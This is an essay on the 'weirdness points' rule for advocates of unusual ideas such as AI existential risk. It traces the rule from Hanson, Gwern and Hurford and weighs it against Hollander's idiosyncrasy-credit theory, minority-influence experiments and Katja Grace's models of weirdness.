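# "Weirdness points" as a budgeting idea in AI risk advocacy

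## The advice and where it came from

"Weirdness points" is a rule of thumb for people who want to win others over to unusual ideas. The idea is that an audience will tolerate only so much oddness from one speaker, and every odd opinion, habit or garment uses up some of that tolerance. The points represent this limited supply, which the speaker should spend on the few unusual views that matter most. Suppose a new employee thinks her firm should scrap annual performance reviews. By this rule, she has a better chance if she raises that alone, in ordinary clothes, than if in the same month she also argues for a four-day week, wants meat off the canteen menu and walks around the office barefoot. Her case against the reviews would be just as good, but her colleagues would be less likely to hear it out.

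The rule comes from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers study cognitive biases and probability in the hope of reasoning better, and took an early interest in artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. People in both communities tend to hold several opinions that their neighbours would find strange, so they often have to decide which ones to mention.

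One of those opinions concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, has warned since the 2000s that such a system could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, a danger usually called AI existential risk. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For most of MIRI's history, its warning lay well outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public debate at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Someone who believes such a warning can practise reticence, withholding it to protect their credibility, or candour, stating it plainly whatever the consequences. The weirdness-points rule recommends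 reticence about most odd things so that people will listen to a few.

### Hanson's contrarians and Gwern's budget

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, was giving similar advice years before anyone wrote the rule down under its present name. The friendliest version is *Dear Young Eccentric*, a letter encouraging people who are naturally odd. Hanson grants that humans are conformist and prefer people who are close to average, except in a few traits such as health, beauty and intelligence. But he thinks eccentrics are penalized mostly for their manner. The successful people he has known with very strange ideas bathe and sleep on a regular schedule, dress modestly, turn up on time and meet their deadlines. They discuss their ideas only when someone is interested.

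He attributes this to dominance. When someone makes a show of defiance, others go out of their way to squash it in public, because doing so shows who is in charge. Unusual abstract ideas provoke much less of this, since few people notice them and fewer care. People with odd ideas don't realize this because they care about ideas more than others do and assume everyone else pays as much attention.

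Hanson's advice differs somewhat from the later rule. On his account, odd ideas do little harm to a person's reputation and odd conduct does a lot, so someone with good manners can have many odd ideas. He even counts it in successful eccentrics' favour that they have many odd ideas they would like to pursue, "instead of just one overwhelming obsession". Someone who budgets weirdness points would tell them to pick one idea and drop the rest, at least in public.

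Hanson is gloomier in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, which looks at how contrarian views harm a career. He imagines two people, one who takes the standard view of a subject and one who takes a contrarian view. The first gets slightly better contacts, posts and publications each year. Suppose the contrarian turns out to be right and the field accepts this after ten to thirty years. Funders and journals entering the new area must then choose between the contrarian, who was there first, and a newcomer who built up prestige by holding the standard view. They tend to choose the newcomer, who knows the standard methods and brings standing to the field. If the newcomer wins the first few such contests, later ones become easier to win. Hanson says he has watched versions of this happen to people he knows, and he counts himself among those it has happened to, along with the physicist Hugh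 Everett and the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

The post also lists conditions under which a contrarian view does its holder little harm: the person holds few such views, holds them outside their specialty, gives them little attention, or adopts them late. The first condition is close to a budget. Hanson then separates the aims of credit and influence, which the later rule does not distinguish. He advises people who want credit to stay conventional until late, then take up a once-contrarian idea that is ripe. He thinks those who want influence can be contrarian early, though still "radical in a conservative way", because influence is easier to get than it looks. An advocate worried about a catastrophe presumably wants influence, so Hanson's advice to them is much bolder than its reputation suggests.

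The earliest of the three posts that later writers cite is Hanson's *Against Free Thinkers*, from June 2007, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Thinking*. It explains why a sensible listener might discount a person with many odd views. Hanson borrows an example from the economist Bryan Caplan, in which a clever applicant without a college degree offers an employer a money-back guarantee on his work. The offer sounds like a bargain, but it makes the employer wonder what is wrong with him. Hanson argues that everyone would be eager to hear odd ideas if people endorsed them only when they had fresh evidence. Because many people endorse them rather freely, listeners have to guess whether a speaker has such evidence. Hanson blames these people for making it hard for someone with real news to show that he is not one of them.

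In this case, a speaker who backs five strange causes has given some evidence about how he picks causes, and the listener makes no error in using it. That makes the discount harder to remove than a prejudice would be, and tidy clothes would only partly reduce it.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist well known on LessWrong, turned Hanson's advice into an explicit budget. *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well* credits all three of Hanson's posts and proposes that people think of themselves as having an "idiosyncrasy budget", which they overspend by refusing to conform in dress, language and ideas all at once. The essay's web address includes the year 2013, but the text cites the 2014 post that made the rule famous, so Branwen has revised it since. The idea of the budget may therefore be older than the essay's title.

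Branwen's own addition is that the more novel a piece of writing's content is, the less novel its form should be. He infers this from a remark in a psychology methods paper that readers distrust what is unfamiliar and are bored by what is too familiar. An essay on genetics can use parables and jokes, but an essay on the future of humanity should look as dry as possible. His test cases are three long stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. The one that was strange in both form and content attracted almost no attention, while a Harry Potter fan fiction that introduced existential risk and cognitive biases into a world familiar to millions of readers was a great success. He also compares Yudkowsky's reception with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Branwen concedes that this is only three examples, that unpopular topics may simply be unpopular, and that he isn't sure he has seen the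 effect in his own work. The evidence is thin, and he picked it after he had the theory. He also suggests that a writer can "buy" more points through polish and association with prestigious institutions, which matters for everything later built on the metaphor.

### The post of November 2014

On 27 November 2014, Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, published the post that gave the idea its standard form, *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014). It appeared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Hurford had heard people talk about weirdness points many times but could not find a definitive account. A commenter told him that social psychologists already called a similar idea "idiosyncrasy credits", from work that Edwin Hollander began in the 1950s, and Hurford added this to the post.

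Hurford starts the post by praising weirdness, since the movements that ended slavery and widened women's roles began with people their contemporaries found strange. He describes a ladder of six steps by which a policy goes from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally law, and gives same-sex marriage as an example of a policy then moving from popular to law. He credits the ladder to Joseph Overton, after whom the Overton window is named, but the commentator Joshua Treviño added the steps later. Hurford thought many ideas current among effective altruists were still "radical", including vegetarianism for everyone, open borders, a universal basic income, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and research on "Friendly AI", the name then used for AI that would be safe for humanity.

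The argument rests on three psychological effects. The absurdity heuristic is the tendency to take an idea less seriously because it sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Social proof is the tendency to believe what others believe, which counts against any view with few adherents. The halo effect is the tendency to judge a whole person by one trait, so that someone who seems strange in one respect comes to seem strange altogether. Hurford points out that the halo effect also works in reverse, so one weird belief looks more normal when the person who holds it is normal in most other ways. From this he draws the metaphor of weirdness as a currency in limited supply.

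Of the three effects, only the halo effect makes one odd view harder to accept because the speaker holds another, and the idea of a budget depends on that link. The absurdity heuristic and social proof penalise each odd idea separately. If they were the only effects, an advocate could argue for open borders on Monday and cryonics on Tuesday without either making the other harder to accept. Even the halo effect doesn't show that the supply of weirdness points is fixed. The "set amount" in the title is a further assumption that the stock is small and the speaker cannot enlarge it (the fixed-stock assumption), and the post gives no argument for it.

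Hurford then makes seven recommendations:

1. Recognise that you have only a few points. Someone who tries to persuade friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Hurford's guess is that pushing any one of these would go much better.
2. Spend the points where they do most good, in the way one would choose between charities. If moving donations to poor countries does more good than campaigning for open borders, leave open borders alone, important as they are.
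3. Dress conventionally. A punk-rock vegan advocate is using up points on a fight against prejudice about looks, and has fewer left for veganism.
4. Prefer an ordinary policy that is almost as good. Looser zoning laws and a better earned income tax credit (an American wage subsidy) would also help the poor, and they sound far less strange than a basic income.
5. Use two techniques from sales. With a foot in the door, one asks for something small and builds up from there. With a door in the face, one asks for something large and then settles for less.
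6. Reconsider which beliefs effective altruism bundles together, and separate some of them.
7. Do more research on all of this, including a proper literature review and market research on how weird people actually find each belief.

The sales techniques on the list have little to do with a budget. The door in the face fits the idea poorly, since it opens with the kind of large, startling request that is supposed to use up goodwill. The preference for ordinary policies is more interesting, because it lets an advocate keep working on several causes while looking odd about only one. A commenter calls this being a "T-shaped" radical, someone who is uncompromising on a single core idea and moderate on the rest. Such a person might protest outside a restaurant chain for not being vegan and still argue for the tax credit when discussing poverty.

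The post's direct advice about AI comes under the sixth heading. In one sentence, worded as a "maybe", Hurford suggests that effective altruists compartmentalise by leaving AI risk to MIRI and not discussing it much on, for instance, the website of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He says in the same passage that he does not want to drop such ideas completely. Under this division of labour, one organisation takes the reputational damage of a strange warning while its allies keep their standing with the public. Here he is advising a whole movement to say less, whereas most of the post is advice for one person talking to friends.

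Hurford opens with a disclaimer that he does not think the support for the post is "all that strong", that he is sceptical himself, and that he will probably make some minor changes to his own life because of it. By the end he is slightly more positive, calling the evidence decent but not great. He cites no experiment comparing how many listeners are persuaded by a speaker who advocates one strange idea and by another who advocates four. He says that he hypothesises the central claim of his first recommendation.

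### What its author said afterwards

One commenter soon collected the main objections, including that an unorthodox belief can make some listeners more attentive and that there is no fixed number of points, and called them collectively "pretty damaging". Hurford replied that the objections were all correct but that he saw them as refinements. He had meant the rule only for advocacy and had failed to say so. He also accepted that people can earn points as well as spend them. He had been writing for a typical effective altruist trying to interest friends in the movement's ideas. He added that famous people are less constrained, because they have already proved themselves and their accomplishments give their strange opinions some credibility.

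That reply is a larger concession than its tone suggests. If points can be earned, the amount is not set, and the title is wrong. The milder advice still holds that, at any given moment, voicing an unusual view hurts a person's credibility, so someone without much of a reputation should think before doing it. Few people would disagree with that. But the stronger version spread, probably because it was in the title, and forum posts were still linking to it in October 2025.

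About seven years after publication, another reader argued that "weird" lumps together several different judgements, such as that a person is unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic, and that each calls for its own remedy. Wildeford replied that this analysis was worth substituting for his own and that his thinking on the issue had changed a lot. In 2022 he wrote that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. He argued that effective altruism had lacked credibility in 2014 and had needed to look a bit more normal to get any. By 2022, he thought, it had credibility, could be weird and ought to stay that way, because weirdness had brought attention to neglected subjects, the first of which he listed as AI risk.

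He had roughly reversed his advice on AI risk but kept the metaphor. The 2022 comment still treats credibility as something a group saves up and then spends, but he had changed his estimate of how much the group has and no longer treated that amount as fixed.

Wildeford does not seem to have returned to weirdness points by name in 2025 or 2026, but his job now involves raising AI risk, a subject he once suggested leaving to MIRI. According to his biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks support from both American parties for policies to prepare the country for superintelligence. The biography also mentions appearances on *Good Morning America* and the *Daily Show*. In September 2025 he published an essay called "If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?" in his newsletter, *The Power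 Law*. He wrote in the subtitle that anyone who isn't at least a little "doomy" about AI isn't paying attention.

This need not mean that he has given up the rule. A person who advocates one alarming idea, holds a respectable job and goes on breakfast television is doing more or less what the 2014 post recommends. The idea has also become easier to voice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes Wildeford's account of a congressional hearing at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*. Wildeford stressed that Krishnamoorthi meant a machine uprising literally, as something Congress should take seriously. By September 2026, there were bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The idea had moved well above "radical" on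 the ladder in Hurford's post in twelve years.

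## Idiosyncrasy credit, the theory behind the metaphor

In 2014, a commenter pointed Hurford to a theory that Edwin Hollander, a psychologist then at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had developed to explain a puzzle about leadership. Hollander noticed that his colleagues described leaders both as upholding the group's norms and as having the freedom to change them, which seemed inconsistent. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) suggested that both descriptions are true at different times. People first earn standing by conforming, and they can later use it to depart from the norms.

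He called this standing "idiosyncrasy credit". It consists of the favourable impressions other members have formed of a person, and is measured by how far that person can stray from the group's expectations before the others punish them.

### How credit builds up and drains away

Credit rises with competence at the group's task, which Hollander called alpha value. It also rises with beta value, his name for qualities unrelated to the task, such as good humour, a pleasant appearance or high standing in some wider circle. Beta value can be negative, for instance when the group is prejudiced against the person. Recent deviation from the group's expectations lowers credit by an amount that depends on how serious and how frequent the deviation is. Hollander wrote no equation for these relations and said they need not be linear.

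When a person's credit falls to zero, the group either presses them to leave or stops thinking of them as a member. Someone who keeps gaining credit eventually passes a threshold beyond which the group will tolerate departures from its common rules. In Hollander's examples, which reflect the 1950s, an American who publicly supported communism would soon use up his credit with society at large, and a fraternity member might be similarly rejected by his peers for growing a beard, although some members could grow one with little penalty.

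People lose credit for a deviation only if others notice it and see it as a deviation. A newcomer who misreads the group can therefore lose credit while trying hard to fit in, and Hollander held that who rises in a group depends in large part on how accurately they perceive its expectations. Anyone who wants to budget their oddness likewise needs to know which of their views a particular audience finds odd. Hurford seems to have recognized this when he asked for market research on how weird people find each belief.

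How much each source of credit counts also depends on the group. Competence matters most in groups formed to get something done, while being liked matters more in social groups without much of a task. An advocate talking to engineers should therefore gain more from making a correct technical point than from dressing well.

### Two newcomers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ana and Ben join a hospital's planning committee on the same day, each with 10 credits. Each month, a member earns 3 credits for sound work and 1 more for following the committee's customs. Ana and Ben both want to make the same startling proposal, that the hospital publish every surgeon's death rate. Whoever makes it loses 12 credits if their balance is below 15 and 6 credits otherwise, and also misses that month's credit for following customs. Ben makes the proposal in his first month, and Ana waits until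 her fourth.

| End of month | Ana (conforms first) | Ben (deviates first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 19 | 13 |
| 5 | 23 | 17 |
| 6 | 27 | 21 |

Ana finishes 6 credits ahead only because she lost fewer credits for the proposal. If each of them had lost 12, both would have finished with 21. Ben's order would still have been riskier, because one mistake in his first weeks would have excluded him. If he had started with 8 credits, the proposal would have ended his membership at once, before anyone had seen much of his work.

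Both of them finish with more credit than they started with, even though each has said something their colleagues found outrageous. Under these rules, earning credit steadily matters more than starting with a lot of it. The ledger tracks how the committee regards Ana and Ben, but not whether the committee will adopt the proposal. Hollander himself warned that plenty of credit need not bring influence. The ledger also leaves out how a three-month delay might harm the patients.

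### What the popular version drops

In Hollander's theory, a person has a separate balance of credit in each group they belong to, so a view that uses up their credit in one group may not reduce it in another. Warning about superintelligence, for example, was ordinary at MIRI in years when it would have startled a physics department. People who talk about weirdness points usually imagine a single balance per person, but on his account they would have to specify the group.

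Hollander also proposed, in a footnote, that the same deviation uses up less credit for a high-status member than for a marginal one, which is why Ana lost half as much as Ben. He applied the idea to gains too, so a person with a large balance earns less credit from one more good deed. If this is right, being odd uses up more credit early in a career than later, and a speaker who saves credit early can deviate more with it later.

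People can lose credit by playing safe. As they rise, the group's expectations of them change, and a leader may be expected to bring in new ideas. Hollander described a leader in that position who takes "a passive and ostensibly safe course, but loses status", because being conventional departs from what the group expects. Leaders can bend the rules that apply to everybody more easily than the expectations attached to their own role. Hollander thought the members probably also need to believe that the leader's wish to belong is strong and sincere. A budget that assumes silence never loses credit doesn't account for any of this.

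Hollander called two of his assumptions "only approximations of reality". One was that other people's impressions add up to a single level of credit, and the other was that the person can know this level and draw on it. He defended them by arguing that people behave as if they were true. People talk about what "they" will think, although "they" seldom agree with one another. This defence is reasonable for a theory about how group members behave, but it is a weaker basis for advice, because the adviser is telling people to ration credit that they cannot observe directly and that may not be a single quantity.

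Because the theory defines credit as the amount of deviation a group will tolerate, saying "she got away with it because she had credit" is circular. The theory can be tested only if researchers measure competence, outside standing or past conformity separately from tolerance and check whether they predict it.

### What the experiments found

In a Hungarian nursery in the 1940s, Ferenc Merei placed older children in small groups of younger ones. The older children who succeeded as leaders went along with the group's habits at first and only later introduced minor variations, which fits the theory well.

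Hollander tested the theory himself in "Competence and conformity in the acceptance of influence" (1960). Groups of four male students worked through fifteen rounds of a choice problem with a fifth man, secretly a confederate of the experimenter, who was right in most rounds. Hollander varied when the confederate began to break the group's agreed procedural rules, for example by speaking out of turn or challenging majority rule. The groups accepted the confederate's recommendations more often as his successes accumulated over the rounds, and more often when he had followed the rules in the early rounds than when he had broken them from the start.

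This supports the idea that people earn credit before they use it, though only for dissenters like the confederate, who behaved oddly but gave correct answers that everyone could check after each round. When someone forecasts a catastrophe, the opinions themselves are odd, and it may be years before anyone can check them.

Willis and Hollander (1963), in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, showed how strongly people can respond to apparent competence. They asked 36 students to judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a stated length, though every line was exactly that length. Each student then saw a partner's supposed answers and could revise their own. Net conformity was the share of disagreements in which the student switched to the partner's answer, minus the share of agreements in which the student switched away from it. It averaged 0.54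 when the partner seemed to have scored 18 out of 20 on a pretest and then to be right 90% of the time, and −0.14 when the partner seemed to have scored 3 out of 20 and then to be right 10% of the time. The instructions and rewards also differed between these groups, with teamwork in one and competition in the other, so the gap can't be attributed to competence alone.

The experiment was designed to demonstrate the difference between independence and anticonformity, which is the more useful part for this topic. An independent person knows what the group expects but gives it no weight, while an anticonformist does the opposite of what the group expects and so depends on the group as much as a conformist does. The employee who goes barefoot in the office to annoy people is an anticonformist, whereas her colleague with an unusual opinion about performance reviews may be independent. In Hollander's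 1958 model, both lose credit for deviating, but Hanson's observation about dominance, that people squash open defiance and mostly ignore odd ideas, suggests that the anticonformist should lose more.

A well-known experiment by Stanley Schachter (1951) complicates the claim that early deviation does lasting damage. According to the textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance*, he had student clubs discuss what to do with a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. One confederate defended the position the club most disliked, usually a long jail sentence, throughout the discussion. Another started with that position but came to agree with the club, and a third agreed with the club from the start. Club members rated the holdout the least desirable colleague and tended to nominate him for the dullest committee. They nominated the convert and the steady conformist equally often for every committee.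 Early deviation did the convert no visible harm, but only because he gave it up, so the result offers little help to an advocate who still holds an unpopular view.

### Dissenters without credit

Some movements have started with people who had very little standing, although Hollander's account implies that someone with no standing should not get far with an unpopular view. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that such people persuade through their style of behaviour, above all through consistency. A person who keeps giving the same answer despite disapproval seems confident and committed, and others begin to wonder what that person has noticed that they have not.

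Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux tested this in 1969. According to tutor2u's study notes, their participants were 172 women who believed they were taking part in research on colour perception. They sat in groups of six and named aloud the colours of 36 slides, all of which were blue. Two women in each group were confederates, and in one condition they called every slide green. The real participants then answered "green" 8.42% of the time, and 32% of them did so at least once. In another condition, the confederates called 24 slides green and the rest blue, and the real participants answered "green" only 1.25% of the time.

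Afterwards the participants judged some ambiguous blue-green slides alone. *Conformity and Deviance* reports that they tended to call these green, particularly if they had sat with consistent confederates. The minority seems to have affected how they saw colours more than what they were willing to say in front of others.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) explained this by arguing that agreeing with a minority is awkward and sometimes forbidden, so people want good reasons before they do it and try hard to see what the minority saw. In public they avoid the minority's answer, because adopting it would make them open deviants too. Anne Maass and Russell Clark found a similar split between public and private views in 1983. Their participants read summaries of a discussion about gay rights in which four people took one side and one person took the other. Participants who expected the group to learn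 their views moved towards the majority, while those who expected to keep their views secret moved towards the minority.

This directly challenges budgeting. On Hollander's account, the newcomer should go along with the group and save dissent for later. Moscovici would expect a newcomer who goes along at first to lose consistency, the one advantage that a dissenter without status has. In theory, an advocate could satisfy both by staying silent on a subject at first. The inconsistent confederates contradicted themselves by calling a third of the slides blue. Silence avoids that contradiction, but an advocate who tells an audience that there is little to worry about and says the reverse a year later has contradicted themselves as the confederates did.

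There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the blue-slide experiment. Even with perfectly consistent confederates, more than nine answers in ten were still blue. In research with mock juries, *Conformity and Deviance* puts the majority's success rate at about 90% and the minority's at about 5%. A minority's influence also depends on what the listener has at stake. Trost, Maass and Kenrick (1992) gave students arguments for a compulsory final examination, attributed either to most students on campus or to a minority. When the examination was to begin in nine years, the arguments were more persuasive coming from the minority. When it was to begin in one year and would apply to the students themselves, the minority's arguments made them think harder, but they thought mostly of objections and did not change their minds. A lone dissenter may therefore have the least success with people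 whose livelihood depends on the conclusion.

Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, doubted that dissent needs a separate psychological explanation. They cited two experiments from 1980 that had failed to support the idea that majorities change what people say and minorities change what they think. Maass and Clark's result came later, so the evidence on this is mixed. Latane and Wolf argued that the influence of any group, large or small, depends on the product of its members' strength, their closeness to the listener in space or time, and their number. Strength includes status and ability, which closely resemble Hollander's credit.

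They proposed the formula I = sNᵗ for the effect of numbers, where I is the impact, N is the number of people taking a position, s is the impact of one person, and t is an exponent below 1, so each additional person adds less impact than the one before. In a study where participants formed an impression of a stranger from one-word descriptions by up to 24 acquaintances, t was 0.49, roughly a square root, so four voices have about twice the impact of one. Some of Moscovici's allies had expected a lone dissenter to have more influence than a larger minority, because she stands out more and has no allies who might contradict her. But when Charlan Nemeth and colleagues set up minorities of different sizes against six ordinary participants in 1977, three dissenters had more influence than one or two.

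If something like the square-root rule holds outside the laboratory, three more organisations joining MIRI in the same warning would have doubled the warning's impact. Hurford's tentative suggestion that effective altruists leave AI risk to MIRI would have meant giving up that gain. However, the other organisations would also have spent their own credit, so the arithmetic does not show that he was wrong.

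Robert Bray, Dennis Johnson and John Chilstrom compared the two strategies directly in a 1982 paper, "Social influence by group members with minority opinions". Some of their confederates went along with a discussion group at first and dissented later, as Hollander would advise, and others dissented consistently from the beginning, as Moscovici would. Both approaches had some influence, but conforming first worked better in groups of men. Because that advantage depended on the sex of the group, it is weak support for a general rule. The result best fits the modest reading that credit helps dissenters but they can have influence without it.

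### Why the middle keeps quiet

Hollander's model describes what a group will tolerate, but not whether people use that tolerance. Their use of it may not vary linearly with status. Sociologists have long suspected that people in the middle of a hierarchy conform most, because they can still rise or fall. Those at the top feel secure enough to deviate, and those at the bottom don't expect to rise, so they have little to gain by conforming.

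Stanford GSB (2001) summarised work by Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman that looked for this pattern in two markets. On Wall Street, securities analysts rarely advise clients to sell a stock, because they may lose their contacts in the company's management. Fewer than 5% of recommendations in 1996 were to sell, and the highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to give that advice. The other market was a set of 516 Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years. Family law had less prestige than corporate law, and the firms at the top and bottom were again the most willing to offer it.

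A low-ranked analyst who says "sell" has hardly any credit, and she speaks up because saving it would get her nowhere. The weirdness-points rule therefore suits people who are trying to rise within the group they are talking to, and is less useful to people the group would never admit. It also predicts that the middle ranks of a profession will keep quiet about a danger, and an observer could easily mistake their caution for disbelief.

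However, Phillips and Zuckerman themselves expected the pattern only in a rather narrow range of settings. The hierarchy has to be stable enough for people at the top to feel safe, but loose enough for people in the middle to fear losing their place. People at the bottom also need some other audience to turn to, or they will conform even more in the hope of being accepted.

Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, found a case where the usual pattern reversed. They studied conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969, when being German or Austrian carried prestige in itself. Among German and Austrian conductors, those of middling reputation conformed most, as expected, but among all other conductors, those of middling reputation conformed least. Prato and colleagues explain this by how secure people feel. A conductor who has risen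 from a less respected group is wary of losing what he has achieved, and one who has yet to achieve anything fears becoming even more of an outsider. Personal success may therefore bring less freedom to people whose background already counts against them.

### From the small group to the public

Hollander thought his concept applied to a whole society as well as to a laboratory group, but he explained how credit forms using an imagined, self-contained group with a shared activity, whose members meet face to face and can all watch one another. Some advocates work in similar settings. An adviser who sees the same officials every month can build a record of being useful and right, and later raise something strange. So can a researcher in a department or a member of a standards committee. For them, the advice to conform first has some experimental support.

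A public audience differs in most of the ways that matter to the model. Viewers of a four-minute interview have not seen the speaker's earlier good conduct, and most of them can't judge her competence. They have to rely on things like a title, a famous employer or a respectable manner, which Hollander called beta value. This supports Hurford's advice on clothes and Branwen's on prestigious institutions, although neither needed the theory to reach that advice. Reaching zero credit also means something different with a public audience, because strangers can't expel an advocate from a group they don't share with her and can only stop listening.

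The evidence for consistency also generalizes poorly. Moscovici's confederates had a captive audience for 36 slides and a question nobody cared about. A small movement has to win attention before its consistency can influence anyone, and it usually faces opponents who are just as consistent.

The effect of numbers has been easier to find among strangers. Latane and Wolf describe an experiment in which 1,008 students on an Ohio campus signed their names under "yes" or "no" to questions about the quality of local newspapers. The sheets already carried between zero and twelve signatures. A single earlier signature won over about 20% of those who would otherwise have taken the opposite side, and each additional signature won over fewer. None of the earlier signers was present, and none had earned influence by conforming first. People may give way more readily on newspaper quality than on the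 future of humanity. Still, this experiment is closer than Hollander's to how a public statement with a list of signatories works.

A public advocate also can't protect separate balances of credit by behaving differently with each group. The fraternity man can shave before he visits his parents, but someone who speaks on television addresses colleagues, officials and strangers at once, and a sentence that earns credit with one group may lose much of it with another.

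## Do unusual views cost credibility, and do the costs add up?

The case for spending weirdness points sparingly is short enough to write out as numbered steps:

1. Voicing an unusual view lowers a speaker's credibility.
2. The costs of different unusual views draw on one pool, so each view leaves less tolerance for the next.
3. The pool is small, and the speaker cannot enlarge it.
4. Keeping quiet about a view costs little.
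5. A speaker should therefore voice only the most important unusual view and keep quiet about the others.

Budgeting weirdness points makes sense only if voicing an odd view lowers an advocate's credibility and also makes listeners less receptive to her other views. Without the second effect, she wouldn't have to choose between her views.

Researchers can fairly easily show that a view makes a speaker less credible by comparing how people rate the speaker with and without it. To show that warnings about superintelligence and support for cryonics draw on the same limited credibility, they would also need to study a speaker who defends both and find that listeners take her warnings less seriously once they know she supports cryonics.

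### Six accounts of what weirdness is

Katja Grace, a researcher best known for surveying AI scientists about the future of their field, published the essay "The economy of weirdness" in March 2015, a few months after Hurford's post. She agreed that people often listen less to an odd activist than to a conventional one. But she thought the reasons mattered, and she set out several models of what weirdness is, which lead to very different advice.

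In the simplest model, weirdness is just a kind of badness. One of Grace's examples is being shockingly unable to open corkscrews. Faults like this may well add up, but nobody saves up goodwill to spend it on a fault. People should reduce this sort of weirdness if they can, just as they should try to be less lazy.

In Grace's next model, people dislike whatever is rare. Anyone who adopts a rare trait makes it slightly less rare, which helps others who want it. Her example is going naked in the street. The world might be better if everyone could do it, but whoever starts will suffer for it. On this model, being odd in public is a personal sacrifice for a common good. An altruist might make several such sacrifices, since in the model one odd trait doesn't weaken the example set by another.

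Grace's third model adds status, and this creates a budget. What matters in this model is how common a trait is among people whom others admire. Each odd trait makes a person less admired, so that person's example does less to promote their other odd traits. The traits therefore draw on a shared budget, which is close to what Hurford had in mind. Grace saw a hint of truth in all three models, but she doubted that altruism explains much weirdness, because people often love being weird.

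Grace's fourth model treats weirdness as divisive, putting off most people and attracting a few. Whether this helps depends on what the speaker needs. Getting a job, or being trusted on routine matters, requires seeming basically all right to nearly everyone. But someone seeking funding for an unusual research organisation needs only a handful of people to like them a great deal, so Grace thought that a trait 90% of people dislike could be worth having in that case.

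It also matters whether the same people dislike each view. Grace's example is a campaigner who wants to abolish the minimum wage. He has already lost the people who hate that idea, so he may as well defend other free-market policies, because the people who remain will probably like those too.

### A hundred listeners

In a hypothetical audience of 100, 70 people would keep listening to someone who warns about superintelligence, and 60 would keep listening to someone who recommends cryonics. An advocate who raises only superintelligence keeps 70 listeners. If she also raises cryonics, the number she keeps depends on how many people are in both groups.

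If the reactions are independent, 60% of the 70 also tolerate cryonics, and she keeps 42. If the reactions overlap fully, everyone who tolerates cryonics also tolerates superintelligence, and she keeps 60. In the worst case, the 30 people who walk out over superintelligence and the 40 who walk out over cryonics are all different people, and she keeps 30.

Whether she should raise both also depends on how much she cares about cryonics. Grace pointed out that a speaker may gain more from a smaller audience that thinks about two of her topics than from a larger one that thinks about only one. Let each listener who hears her out on superintelligence count as 1, and each who hears her out on cryonics count as *w*. Sticking to superintelligence is then worth 70, and raising both is worth the number of remaining listeners times (1 + *w*).

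| Overlap between the two groups | Listeners left | Lost by adding cryonics | Raising both pays if *w* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |
| None beyond chance (independent) | 42 | 28 | 0.67 |
| As little as possible | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |

To be worth mentioning, cryonics needs to matter only about a sixth as much as superintelligence if the audience's reactions to the two fully overlap, but two-thirds as much if the reactions are independent. Hurford's advice is therefore good for someone who thinks one cause is far more important than the rest, but poor for someone who has several causes of similar importance and whose audience tends to accept or reject them together.

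For an organisation with a single purpose, *w* is zero, and adding cryonics loses listeners in every row. Grace made this point with the example of a whale charity. One of its staff might do best by campaigning for both whales and bad haircuts, but the charity would much prefer them to campaign only for whales.

The sums omit two effects that Grace mentioned. Listeners may divide their attention between the topics, so the second would add less than assumed in the table. People who come to dislike a speaker may also come to dislike her causes, so the 28 who leave over cryonics could end up more hostile to warnings about superintelligence than if they had never heard one.

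### Changing the company, or the inference

In Grace's fifth model, what counts as weird depends on the group, much as in Hollander's theory, and people can often choose their group. One reader of Hurford's post wrote that he could talk about open borders among students with little loss of credibility, while the Christians he spent time with refused to consider cryonics. If a person can change her company, the people who object drift away once, and she can then be as odd as she likes without further loss. The wisest way to use up a weirdness budget would be "fast and completely", the reverse of Hurford's advice. This suits someone looking for friends or collaborators, but is less useful to someone who has to persuade a particular legislature.

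In the sixth model, weirdness is a signal. A man who arrives at a job interview in a torn shirt seems not to know how people dress for interviews, or not to own a better shirt. If he explains that he caught it on a shrub on the way in, most of the bad impression disappears, because the interviewer no longer draws the same conclusion from the torn shirt.

Hanson similarly argues that sensible people discount contrarians because they are guessing how carefully contrarians choose what to believe. If so, a second odd view could damage a speaker's credibility more than the first, because two strange opinions look less like a fluke. It could also do less damage, because a listener who has already decided that the speaker will believe anything learns little from another example. This explanation also suggests a remedy other than silence. Someone who warns about superintelligence can show in detail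 that she understands how current systems work, which makes it harder to suppose that she got the idea from films.

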